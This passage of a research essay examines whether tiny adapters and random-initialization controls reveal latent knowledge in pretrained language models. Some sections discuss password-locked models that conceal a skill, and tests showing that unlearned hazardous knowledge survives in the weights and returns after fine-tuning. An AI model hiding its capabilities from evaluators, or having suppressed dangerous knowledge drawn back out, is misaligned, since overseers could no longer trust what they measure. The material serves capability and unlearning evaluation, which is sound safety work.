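Recording one of 200 possible answers takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so 1,600 bits could record about 210 unrelated answers. The practical limit is probably lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They measured whole models, but at the same rate a 100-parameter adapter would hold only about 26 answers.

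The argument is weaker for tasks with a short rule. "Reverse the string" covers infinitely many input–output pairs but takes very few bits to state. If 100 trained parameters made a random network reverse strings, the task-specific part of the solution would fit in 1,600 bits, and the random weights would contribute only general-purpose computation.

Such an adapter could also work on new examples. For any single setting of the adapter, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result in probability) limits how misleading the training error can be. The chance that it falls below the true error by more than ε on n independent examples is at most e^(−2nε²). An adapter with k bits has at most 2ᵏ settings, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most 2ᵏ times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least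 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For k = 1,600, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is

√((1,109 + 3) / 20,000) ≈ 0.24

An adapter that gets 5% of its training examples wrong would therefore have a true error of at most about 29%. With 100,000 16-bit parameters, the added term would be above 7, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

The bound is the same for a pretrained base and a random one, as long as nobody used these training examples to produce the base. Pretraining can only change whether some setting of the adapter achieves a low training error. Suppose the task is to predict 10,000 coin flips. Every setting has a true error of 50%, so with 95% probability none of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰ settings gets more than about 74% of the training examples right. An adapter that does much better than that has found a real pattern, but an adapter on a random base might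 find it too if the pattern is simple enough.

### Which parameters to train

The capacity argument also assumes that the choice of parameters carries no information about the task. This is true if the parameters are chosen at random. But if the experimenter uses the training data to pick 100 parameters out of 7.6 billion, the choice can encode up to about 2,760 bits, much as the pattern of a mask can. That is more than the parameters' values can hold, and counting these bits raises the added term in the example from 0.24 to 0.39.

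The choice of which parameters to train can also make a large difference to performance. *FISH-Tuning* (2025) selects parameters by their Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small changes to a parameter affect the model's predictions. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy hardly fell as the share of trained parameters shrank, but it fell sharply when the parameters were chosen at random.

This makes it less likely that an arbitrary small set of parameters would be enough. The results don't necessarily conflict, because recovering "up to" half the gap is a best case. Training settings also matter. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size because the size of an update affects how quickly the model learns.

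### Thirteen parameters and reinforcement learning

Ordinary LoRA can't shrink to 13 parameters, because even at rank 1 it trains two vectors for every matrix it adapts. The method that Morris and colleagues developed, TinyLoRA, fixes the directions of the change in advance and trains only how to combine them:

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, S and V come from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W, which splits W into directions ordered by how strongly W amplifies them. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training changes only the numbers v, which many pretrained matrices can share.

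Even the fixed part of this adapter therefore contains information from pretraining. In a random-initialization control, U, S and V would come from random matrices, so it would change both the base model and the adapter's directions.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and competition problems. The last column is calculated from the averages.

| Qwen2.5 model | Trained parameters | Untrained | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap recovered |
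|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 48.0% | 29% |
| 3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| 7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
| 7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
| 7B-Math | 196 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
| 7B-Math | 392 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 59.5% | 70% |

Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from another paper, so differences in testing could have affected the shares in the last column. On GSM8K, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. This fits the elicitation account if larger models know more mathematics, but it could also mean that each parameter has more influence in a larger network. A random-initialization control at several sizes would help distinguish between these explanations.

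The training method mattered too. These adapters were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce written solutions. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning, while training 120 parameters gave 95% and 84%. The paper reports two scores for the untrained model. If the higher one, 88.2%, is correct, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at both sizes.

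Morris and colleagues suggest that training on written solutions fills the adapter with irrelevant details of wording, whereas a reward carries at most one bit about whether an attempt succeeded. During training, the model attempted each of 7,500 GSM8K problems four times in each of three passes, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. The adapter's 13 parameters could store at most 208 bits.

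With k = 208 and n = 7,500, the bound's added term is about 0.10, so this adapter had little room to overfit the training problems. The guarantee fails if the pretraining data contained those problems, because the base model would then depend on them. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar examples. They also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. An adapter can therefore succeed by bringing out memorized solutions, which are a narrower kind of latent knowledge than a general ability to reason.

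### Reweighting answers the model already gives

Reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions that the model produces during training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases its definition of elicitation on this limit. The paper defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce with limited sampling and search. Training that makes some of these behaviours more likely is elicitation, while training that adds new behaviours to the set is creation.

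Their argument uses a formula from statistical physics. Suppose training maximizes reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its original distribution of answers. The best possible distribution is then

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z

In this formula, p₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 0.1. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises a 1% chance of answering correctly to 99.6%, but a one-in-a-billion chance to only about 0.002%.

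A large gain in accuracy can therefore come from making rare correct answers common. Li and Liu argue that when a problem requires a long series of unlikely steps, and the model almost never completes a correct solution, progress comes from adding search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information. They consider this closer to creating a capability. Supervised fine-tuning can also create capabilities if its demonstrations contain solutions the model could not have reached itself.

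This definition suggests testing for a skill by sampling the original model many times, without an adapter. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. Without adapter training, the 7B-Instruct model solved at least 76% of GSM8K problems, which is more direct evidence that it already had the skill than the adapter's small size is.

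Repeated sampling can mislead when there are only a few possible answers. Even a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of picking the correct option at least once in ten attempts. Li and Liu also report no experiments and give no single way to measure accessible support, which depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

### Good solutions near pretrained weights

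If a pretrained model already has a skill, a random change to its weights might be enough to bring it out. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests this idea with a method that makes many copies of a model, randomly changes the weights of each, keeps the copies that do best on a task, and combines their answers by voting. For current large models, the method is competitive with standard reinforcement learning.

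Each random change can affect billions of weights, but selecting among the changes takes very little information. Choosing the best 10 of 1,000 versions, for example, takes about 78 bits, less than half the capacity of the 13-parameter adapter. The number of changed parameters is a poor guide to how much information about the task the selection used.

*Neural Thickets* reports that task-specialized versions of a model are common near the weights of large, well-pretrained models but extremely rare near those of small models, where finding them requires a structured search such as gradient descent. This supports the elicitation account, but comparing small and large models can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

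The matching control would apply the same method to a random network of the same size. Adding random changes to random weights gives another random network, so the method would amount to drawing 1,000 random networks and keeping the best 10. This is very unlikely to produce a network that solves arithmetic word problems, although it might find one slightly better than chance at an easy classification task. A second control should combine the answers of unselected versions of the pretrained model by voting, because voting alone can raise accuracy.

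### Excess description length

An adapter's capacity is only an upper limit on what it learned. Donoway and colleagues try to measure how much useful information a model actually takes from its training data. They call their measure excess description length, or EDL, and compute it as follows:

1. Before training on an example, have the model predict the label. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits.
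2. Train the model on that example, then move on to the next.
3. Add up the costs over the first pass through all n examples.
4. Finish training and measure the final model's average cost per label on new examples.
5. Multiply this average by n and subtract it from the total in step 3.

In one line:

EDL = total cost while learning − n × final cost per new example

The total in step 3 is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and an identical copy of the model and trains it in the same way. The subtraction removes the bits for what the final model still cannot predict. If the labels are random, each label takes the same number of bits to send before and after training, so the EDL is zero.

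One of the paper's toy models represents elicitation. A learner considers eight possible rules equally likely, and each rule gives a different label for the first example. The correct label therefore has a probability of 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. It also identifies the rule, so later labels take 0 bits and the EDL stays at 3 − 0 = 3 bits however many examples follow. A pretrained model with eight relevant skills might similarly need just one example to show which skill to use.

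Another toy model represents teaching. The task has K separate concepts, and the learner must see an example of each. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The table compares the eight-rule task with a task of 100 concepts in which each concept saves 1 bit.

| Examples | Eight rules: total EDL | Eight rules: EDL per example | 100 concepts: total EDL | 100 concepts: EDL per example |
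|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 0.30 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3 bits | 0.03 | 26 bits | 0.26 |
| 179 | 3 bits | 0.017 | 53 bits | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 3 bits | 0.003 | 100 bits | 0.10 |

Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes. It falls from the start when the learner only has to select a rule, but first rises and then falls when the learner has to learn many concepts.

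The paper also argues that a yes/no label can provide more than one bit. This is true of a single surprising label. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" provides 3 bits. But "no" is far more likely and provides only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. The paper is wrong to claim that the average information a label gives about the rule (their mutual information) can be larger than the label's entropy, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable.

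The toy models differ in how many separate things the learner must find out, not in whether pretraining supplied them. An adapter on a random base might also show falling EDL per example if the task had one simple rule that the adapter could find quickly. Learning the answer format can also distort the curve, because a model may pick up the format from a few examples long before it learns the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

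### Changing what the model knows beforehand

Showing that the EDL pattern depends on prior knowledge requires changing that knowledge. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports controlled experiments that causally link the pattern to the model's prior knowledge of the task. As with password-locked models, the experimenters control whether the model has the skill before fine-tuning.

Donoway and colleagues describe one of these interventions in their theoretical paper. They first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured its EDL on the target task. This preparation changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the training labels, EDL dropped almost to zero, which confirms that it measures learnable structure in the data and not just the amount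 of training.

*Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

In the experiments, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and above about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, that is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 bits for elicitation and about 100,000 bits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these thresholds remains an open question, so they are not yet a general test for latent knowledge.

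The intervention is good evidence that prior knowledge can produce the elicitation pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern requires such knowledge. Donoway and colleagues describe no experiments with a randomly initialized base model, so a random network might show the same pattern on an easy task. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training choices. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't be applied directly to the 13-parameter results, which came from reinforcement learning.

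### When a parameter count is enough

A small parameter count is persuasive by itself when the adapter's capacity, including any information used to choose its parameters, is far below what the task requires. This is clearest in tests of many unrelated facts. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with 200 possible answers each, and a 1,600-bit adapter raises its accuracy from 5% to 60%. The adapter could have stored only about 210 answers, or 2% of the total, so nearly all of the 55-point gain must depend on information in the base model. If the training data neither contain nor imply the test answers, the gain would depend on the base model even with a large adapter.

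Arithmetic word problems are harder to judge because nobody knows the minimum number of bits they require. The rules of arithmetic are short, but understanding the problems takes broad knowledge of language. The random copy of Olmo3-7B that Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, even with much larger adapters. This result is better evidence for elicitation than the small size of the 13-parameter adapter, although it comes from a different model.

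A random-base control is still necessary when a task might have a short rule, when guessing or learning the format can produce much of the score, or when the experimenter used the task's data to select the parameters. Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to do modular addition perfectly, but they used about 204,000 parameters, so their result doesn't show that 100 would be enough. The capacity argument rarely applies to ordinary adapters, so most of them need the control too. A rank-8 LoRA on a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can hold 256,000 bits, and a language model has hundreds of such matrices.

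## What the comparison can and cannot establish

A random-initialization control shows how much an adapter's score depends on pretraining, but not whether pretraining supplied knowledge of the task or something more general.

### The cases side by side

The table collects the main cases. Scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise, and a dash means that the study did not report the figure.

| Study | Trained part | Task | Random base | Pretrained base | All weights trained from a random start |
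|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Scales and offsets, 110-layer ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | – | 93.3% |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | Mask over single weights, Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.3% | – | 78.1% |
| Mudrakarta and colleagues | Scales, biases and last layer, MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 20% | 47.8% | 71.8% |
| Rothermel and colleagues | Normalization, input and output layers, GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 in patches | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% |
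| Zhong and Andreas | Embeddings, transformer | Modular addition | 100% | – | 100% |
| Zhong and Andreas | Embeddings, transformer | Arbitrary pairs | 4.5% | – | 80.5% |
| Hazan and colleagues | Rank-8 LoRA, four hidden layers | MNIST | 96.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Hazan and colleagues | Rank-8 LoRA and embeddings, 900M language model | Wikipedia text (loss, lower is better) | 3.95 | – | 3.16 |
| Cao and colleagues | Mask over neurons, BERT | Parsing (attachment score) | 39.8 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
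| Yasuno | Rank-8 LoRA on attention, 3D vision transformer | Four cell structures | 25% | – | 48.6% |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Best of several methods, Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | – |

Only four of the eleven rows include a pretrained base. The other seven show how well an adapter can perform on random weights, but not how much pretraining would have improved it.

Random bases did well when the answer followed from a fairly simple pattern in the input and there were many labelled examples to learn from, such as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In the easiest case, Hazan and colleagues used rank-1 adapters on random weights to predict the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. ImageNet is much harder, and the random network that nearly matched full training on it had a very large adapter, a mask that could hold about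 61 million bits.

The size of the base network also matters. Frankle and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 6 points each time the number of BatchNorm parameters doubled, over a range from 1,120 (in a 14-layer network) to 64,700 (in an 866-layer one). A low score from a random base may therefore mean only that the network was too small.

Adapters on random bases did badly on parsing, arithmetic word problems and arbitrary pairs. For parsing, the adapter had little training data, and for the pairs it had no pattern to learn. LoRA on random weights also stayed at chance on cell images with just four classes, so adapters on a random base can fail even when a task looks simple.

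### The argument from a small adapter

The usual argument for latent knowledge has three premises:

1. The adapter is small.
2. An adapter this small cannot learn the task from the training data.
3. The pretrained model does the task well once the adapter is trained.

The conclusion is that the base already held the knowledge.

An adapter can be small in the number of parameters it trains, the rank of the change it makes, or the directions in which it can move the weights. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that these are separate design choices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at rank 8, ordinary LoRA trains 16,000 parameters. LoRA-XS also makes a rank-8 change but trains only 64 parameters, an 8 × 8 matrix between two fixed matrices computed from the pretrained weights. Another variant, MoRA, makes higher-rank changes than LoRA with a similar number of parameters, based on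 the argument that low rank can limit memorization. An adapter that is small in one of these senses can still have enough freedom to learn the task.

A small adapter can sometimes learn a task that the base model has no knowledge of. On MNIST, rank-8 LoRA reached 96.3% accuracy with all frozen weights set to zero, so the adapter learned to recognize digits without help from them. Training only BatchNorm scales and offsets does require a nonzero base, but this reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random base, which contained no knowledge of the images.

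Theory supports the same conclusion for large enough adapters. Zeng and Lee's theorem for transformers requires the weight matrices of the frozen and target networks, and certain combinations of them, to be invertible, which random matrices almost always are. The frozen network does not have to have learned anything about the task, though the adapter rank the theorem requires is far higher than engineers normally use.

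These cases show that anyone who uses the argument has to defend its second premise for the particular adapter, task and training data, though they don't show that every small adapter can learn every task. Counting the adapter's bits is sometimes enough to defend the premise, but ordinary adapters usually have too much capacity for this to work.

### The argument with a control

A random-initialization control replaces the claim about size with a measurement:

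1. The adapter succeeds on the pretrained base.
2. The same adapter fails on a random base, even with well-chosen training settings.
3. The two networks differ only in their frozen weights.

Pretraining therefore supplied something the adapter needed. This argument works for an adapter of any size, but it does not show that the model knew the task, because pretraining can help in other ways.

Pretraining can help by supplying general features or operations. In Lu and colleagues' original GPT-2 experiments, a transformer pretrained only to remember random bit strings classified handwritten digits almost as well as GPT-2. Pretraining can also help by giving the activations a suitable scale. When Lu and colleagues gave random weights the same mean and spread as GPT-2's, most of the pretraining advantage disappeared on three tasks.

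Pretrained weights may also make it easier for training to find a good adapter. Hazan and colleagues leave open whether their adapters fall short of full training because no better adapters exist or because gradient descent gets stuck before finding them. If it gets stuck less often on pretrained weights, the pretrained base will score higher even if pretraining gave it no knowledge of the task.

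### A chemistry reader and a fiction reader

A hypothetical example shows how much "pretraining helped" can differ from "the model knew." Two language models have the same architecture, but one was pretrained on chemistry textbooks and other English text, and the other only on novels. An experimenter adapts both models and a randomly initialized copy to a four-option chemistry quiz, using the same LoRA setup and the same 1,000 training questions.

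Before adaptation, both pretrained models might score zero because neither answers with a single letter. After adaptation, the experimenter gives two quizzes. The first rewords questions about the facts used in training, and the second asks about facts that the training questions neither contain nor imply.

| Frozen base | Same facts, new wording | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27% | 25% |
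| Read only fiction | 55% | 26% |
| Read chemistry | 80% | 70% |

On the first quiz, the fiction reader has a pretraining advantage of 28 points, even though it had no chemistry knowledge to elicit. It learned from the training questions that neon rarely reacts, and because it already knew English, it could answer a test question that worded the same fact differently. The random network knew no English, so it could not do this. An experimenter who tested only the fiction reader and the random copy might wrongly conclude that novels had taught the model chemistry.

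On the first quiz, the chemistry reader beats random weights by 53 points, but much of that lead could come from an ability to read that the fiction reader shares. The chemistry reader's 25-point lead over the fiction reader is therefore better evidence of chemical knowledge. The second quiz gives stronger evidence still, because the chemistry reader beats chance there while the fiction reader scores at chance.

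### Four outcomes

The result of a random-initialization control usually takes one of four forms.

| Pretrained base | Random base | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The adapter's success is not evidence of latent knowledge. | The model may still have the knowledge. |
| High | Near chance | Pretraining supplied something the adapter needed. | It may have been general features, scale or easier training. |
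| High | In between | Pretraining raised the score, but the adapter can learn part of the task without it. | The gap does not measure how much the model knew. |
| Low | Low | This adapter, trained this way, fails on both bases. | Another adapter or a prompt may bring the knowledge out. |

When the pretrained and random models both score high, the adapter may be solving the task without using what the pretrained model knows. Suppose an experimenter hides a model's skill at modular addition behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with other skills, and then trains new embeddings on tens of thousands of solved sums. A wide random transformer reaches 100% under such training, so the locked model cannot do better. The pretraining advantage would therefore be zero even though the experimenter knows the model has the skill.

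Networks with equal final scores can also have learned different amounts. Excess description length, Donoway and colleagues' proposed measure of absorbed information, depends on a network's starting weights, so an experimenter could compute it for both bases. If the two adapted networks end with the same loss on new examples, their excess description lengths differ only by the difference in how many bits it took to encode the labels during the first pass through the data. A pretrained base that needed 200 bits where a random one needed 20,000 would have had a large head start. Comparing only the final scores would miss that head start, though it could still come from good features rather than knowledge of the task.

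Hazan and colleagues find that low-rank adapters on random weights come close to full training. This shows that a network can do the task with few trained parameters, but it does not support their inference that the surplus parameters of a fully trained network "carry no task-specific function". A fully trained network may spread what it has learned across many weights, and a pretrained model may hold knowledge that an adapter on random weights does not need.

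The gap between the pretrained and random bases is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the pretrained model's latent knowledge. Suppose the pretrained base scores 90% and the random one 60%. The 30-point gap is an underestimate if the pretrained model already encoded all the answers, including those the adapter could have learned without it. But the model may have encoded none of them and reached 90% because its features made the training examples easier to learn from, in which case the gap is an overestimate.

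Low scores on both the pretrained and the randomly initialized base are weak evidence that the pretrained base lacks the knowledge, because the adapter may be unable to use what the base contains. Mudrakarta and colleagues scored 6.4% on ImageNet with one adapter and 29.2% with another on the same pretrained network.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers may object that a random network is too weak a control on language tasks. It has not learned any language, so almost any pretrained language model will beat it, whatever that model knows about the subject. Suppose that 99% of models that know chemistry would beat a random network on a chemistry quiz, and so would 95% of models that know English but not chemistry. An experimenter who initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of knowing chemistry should raise that estimate only to about 51% after seeing it win.

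This is a good reason not to make much of a pretrained base beating a random one, but the control can still give surprising results. The random copy of Olmo3-7B passed about a quarter of an instruction-following test. In the forecasting experiments of Tan and colleagues, a frozen pretrained GPT-2 had at most about 3% less error than a frozen random one. Without the control, the pretrained models' results in both cases would have looked like better evidence for pretraining than they were. When the random base fails completely, a base that can read but lacks knowledge of the subject makes a more demanding comparison.

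A random base may also fail because it is hard to train. Hazan and colleagues give two examples. In their largest MNIST network, rank-1 LoRA reached 92.1% when the matrix B started at zero and 61.3% when it started at random values. At rank 8, both versions reached about 97%. In a deep graph network, random weights not scaled to layer width produced a starting loss of about 170 billion, and scaling them solved the problem. Either mistake would create a large pretraining advantage that had nothing to do with knowledge.

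Training difficulty does not explain every gap. After Rothermel and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each base, pretrained GPT-2 still scored 10.5 points higher than the random version at classifying images pixel by pixel. And even if pretraining only made training easier, the controlled argument's conclusion would still be true, because the adapter did need something from pretraining, though that would not be knowledge of the task.

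A third objection, that the control is unnecessary when better evidence exists, is correct. The best example comes from research on removing knowledge from language models.

### Testing on facts the training data could not teach

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. An unlearned model may stop giving the answers while its weights still contain them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell hidden information from removed information:

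1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events.
2. Split the facts at random into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
4. Fine-tune the model on the training set.
5. Test it on the held-out set.

The model cannot learn the held-out answers from fine-tuning, because the training facts do not imply them. If it gives those answers after fine-tuning, its weights must have already contained them. Fine-tuning on the training facts can bring back the held-out facts because the unlearning method suppressed both in the same way.

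Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and divided each collection of facts into five sets of 157. They fine-tuned on four sets, or 628 facts, and tested on the fifth. Three unlearning methods had lowered the model's accuracy to varying degrees. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on held-out facts from pretraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

This percentage includes correct guesses, since the questions had four options. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all its knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, or 31% of the original score. A model at 88% of the original score would get 70.4%. That is still a large recovery, about 83% of the original model's margin above chance.

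The test depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birth years for invented people. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its highest score in several attempts was 31.2%, while guessing gives 25%. The margin of error is about 5 points, and taking the highest score biases the result upward, so the model learned little or nothing about the remaining birth years from the ones it was trained on. This control serves the same purpose as a randomly initialized base model, but uses a network that can already read the questions and learn their format.

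They also tried the test on a model whose knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning raised it to 83%.

The same design would work for an adapter. The experimenter would no longer have to show that the adapter is too small to learn the answers, because even a very large adapter cannot learn answers that its training data do not contain or imply. The experimenter would still need to choose facts that are hard to predict from one another. The boiling points of similar compounds tend to rise with molecular size, so a fiction reader could learn the trend from some compounds and apply it to others. The years in which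 chemists discovered the elements would be a better choice.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report even simpler evidence from tests of two unlearning methods on questions about hazardous knowledge and a new set of biology questions. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the models' original performance, though that data could hardly have taught the missing answers. Without any training, giving the model five worked examples or rewording the question sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

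Success on held-out facts is strong evidence that the base model held them, but failure does not prove that it lacked them. Deeb and Roger note that if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. They also say the test does not suit skills such as coding. Training on some programming problems can improve a model's performance on others, so there is no clean way to separate what the model learned from those problems and what it could already do.

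### When the control is needed

The random-initialization control is most useful for skills and rules, such as classifying images, tagging words and adding numbers, where training examples help with the test examples. If the adapter is also large enough to learn the task, only a comparison with another base can show whether pretraining contributed to the result. Researchers also need a comparison to measure how much pretraining contributed, even when they have other evidence that the model had some of the skill.

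Experimenters can omit the random-initialization control when the claim is about separate facts and the test facts are independent of the training data. They should still run the same fine-tuning on a model that lacks the facts, to check that the training set doesn't reveal the answers.

Sampling the original model many times can also replace the control if the questions have open-ended answers that are hard to guess. Li and Liu stress that the result depends on the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so showing that it could in principle produce a correct answer is not enough to establish latent knowledge.

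## How to run a fair comparison

A random-initialization control is fair only if the experimenter tries as hard to make the random base succeed as the pretrained one. These steps guard against the mistakes in tuning, training time and scaling that affected earlier studies:

1. List every parameter that training will change.
2. Use the same architecture, training data and number of steps for both bases.
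3. Match the scale of the random weights to that of the pretrained ones.
4. Tune the learning rate separately for each base.
5. Repeat each run with several random seeds and report the spread.
6. Repeat the comparison over a range of adapter sizes.
7. Add bases that lie between random and pretrained, and test the adapter on a model with a known hidden skill.

### What to hold fixed

The list of trained parameters should include the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization parameters, which can be much larger than the adapter. In Hazan and colleagues' largest language model, the trained embeddings had about 15 times as many parameters as the low-rank adapters.

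A control that randomizes the frozen layers but keeps the pretrained embeddings measures only what the pretrained layers contribute. In networks with BatchNorm, the experimenter should recompute the feature means and standard deviations on the task's data for both the pretrained and the random base, or for neither.

Training both bases for the same number of steps is fair only if that number is large enough for the slower base. The experimenter can train the slower base until its score on validation data (examples set aside for tuning) levels off, then use that number of steps for both. The experimenter should not use the test data until all these choices are final.

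### Learning rates, scale and seeds

A learning rate that suits one base may not suit the other, as the dispute over frozen GPT-2 showed. A reasonable search covers seven rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, each about three times the one before. If the best rate is at either end of the range, the search should extend further in that direction. Both bases should get the same number of attempts, because the best of 20 runs tends to beat the best of five by luck alone. The best rate can also change with the adapter's size, so each size needs its own search.

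To match the scale, the experimenter measures the mean and standard deviation of each pretrained matrix and draws the random weights from a distribution with the same values. This doesn't always help, and it lowered Lu and colleagues' score on CIFAR-10. It is safer to try the architecture's standard initialization as well and keep whichever does better on the validation data.

Scores on a random base vary for an extra reason, because each seed should draw new frozen weights as well as a new starting point for the adapter. If n₁ runs on one base have a standard deviation of s₁, and n₂ runs on the other have s₂, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

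√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs with the pretrained base and 4 points with the randomly initialized one, with five runs each. The standard error of the difference in means is √(4/5 + 16/5) = 2 points, so a difference of 3 points could easily be chance.

### Two curves instead of one score

The result of a comparison at one adapter size can depend heavily on the size chosen. The experimenter should train adapters of several sizes on both the pretrained and randomly initialized bases, then plot score against the logarithm of the number of trained parameters, with one curve for each base. The table gives an invented example with LoRA.

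| Rank | Pretrained base | Random base | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 33 points |
| 16 | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| 64 | 88% | 75% | 13 points |
| 256 | 89% | 84% | 5 points |

The vertical gap is the difference in score at a given adapter size, which is the pretraining advantage at that size. For the same two networks, an experimenter who tested only rank 4 would report an advantage of 33 points, and one who tested only rank 256 would report 5 points.

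The horizontal gap is the difference in adapter size needed for the same score. The pretrained base reaches 75% at rank 4 and the random one at rank 64, so the random base needs an adapter 16 times as large. The factor is also 16 at 60% and 84%, so in this example one number summarizes the horizontal gap, while the vertical gap changes from row to row. Real curves may not be so regular. If the random base never reaches a score, the experiment gives only a minimum for the horizontal gap at that score.

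The gap between the pretrained and random curves should shrink at large adapter sizes regardless of the pretrained model's latent knowledge, because a large enough adapter can overwrite either base. The gap can also be small at the smallest sizes, where the adapter may be too weak to change either network's answers. A third curve, for a base with all weights set to zero, shows the adapter size at which the frozen random weights stop contributing. In Hazan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, that happened at rank 2.

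Neither gap measures knowledge directly, because general features or a better scale can widen both.

Experimenters can also measure the horizontal gap, the difference in how much training data two models need to reach the same performance. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared billion-parameter language models pretrained with medical text filtered out. One model's pretraining also included steps that deliberately made it worse at such text. To predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, it needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had only missed the text. Active suppression can therefore make a model harder to teach than filtering alone does. This makes a suppressed model a poor control, because it would exaggerate how much an ordinary model knew.

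### Bases between random and pretrained

A random base lacks everything that pretraining provides, so beating it does not show which part of pretraining helped. Other bases lack less.

| Base | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | The architecture, including any shortcut connections | All frozen features |
| Random weights | Varied features of the input | Anything learned |
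| Pretrained weights, shuffled within each matrix | The exact set of values in each matrix | Their arrangement |
| Pretrained on synthetic data | General operations, such as copying and matching | Natural language and facts |
| Pretrained on unrelated text | The ability to read | The topic, and much general knowledge |
| Pretrained with the topic filtered out | Language and most general knowledge | The topic |

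Shuffling a matrix's entries matches the scale more strictly. It preserves the mean, the standard deviation and any unusually large weights, which a bell-shaped distribution would not reproduce. But it can change what the matrix does to its input. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0) turns the input (1, −1) into (0, 0), erasing the difference between the two numbers. Shuffling its entries can give the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), which turn the same input into (3, −3) without losing any information. A shuffled base might therefore do better or worse than the original for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

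Another control preserves how strongly each weight matrix amplifies its input but randomizes the directions. The experimenter factors each matrix as USVᵀ by singular value decomposition, keeps S, and replaces U and V with random orthogonal matrices. If the adapter does as well on this base as on the pretrained one, its success required only suitable amplification.

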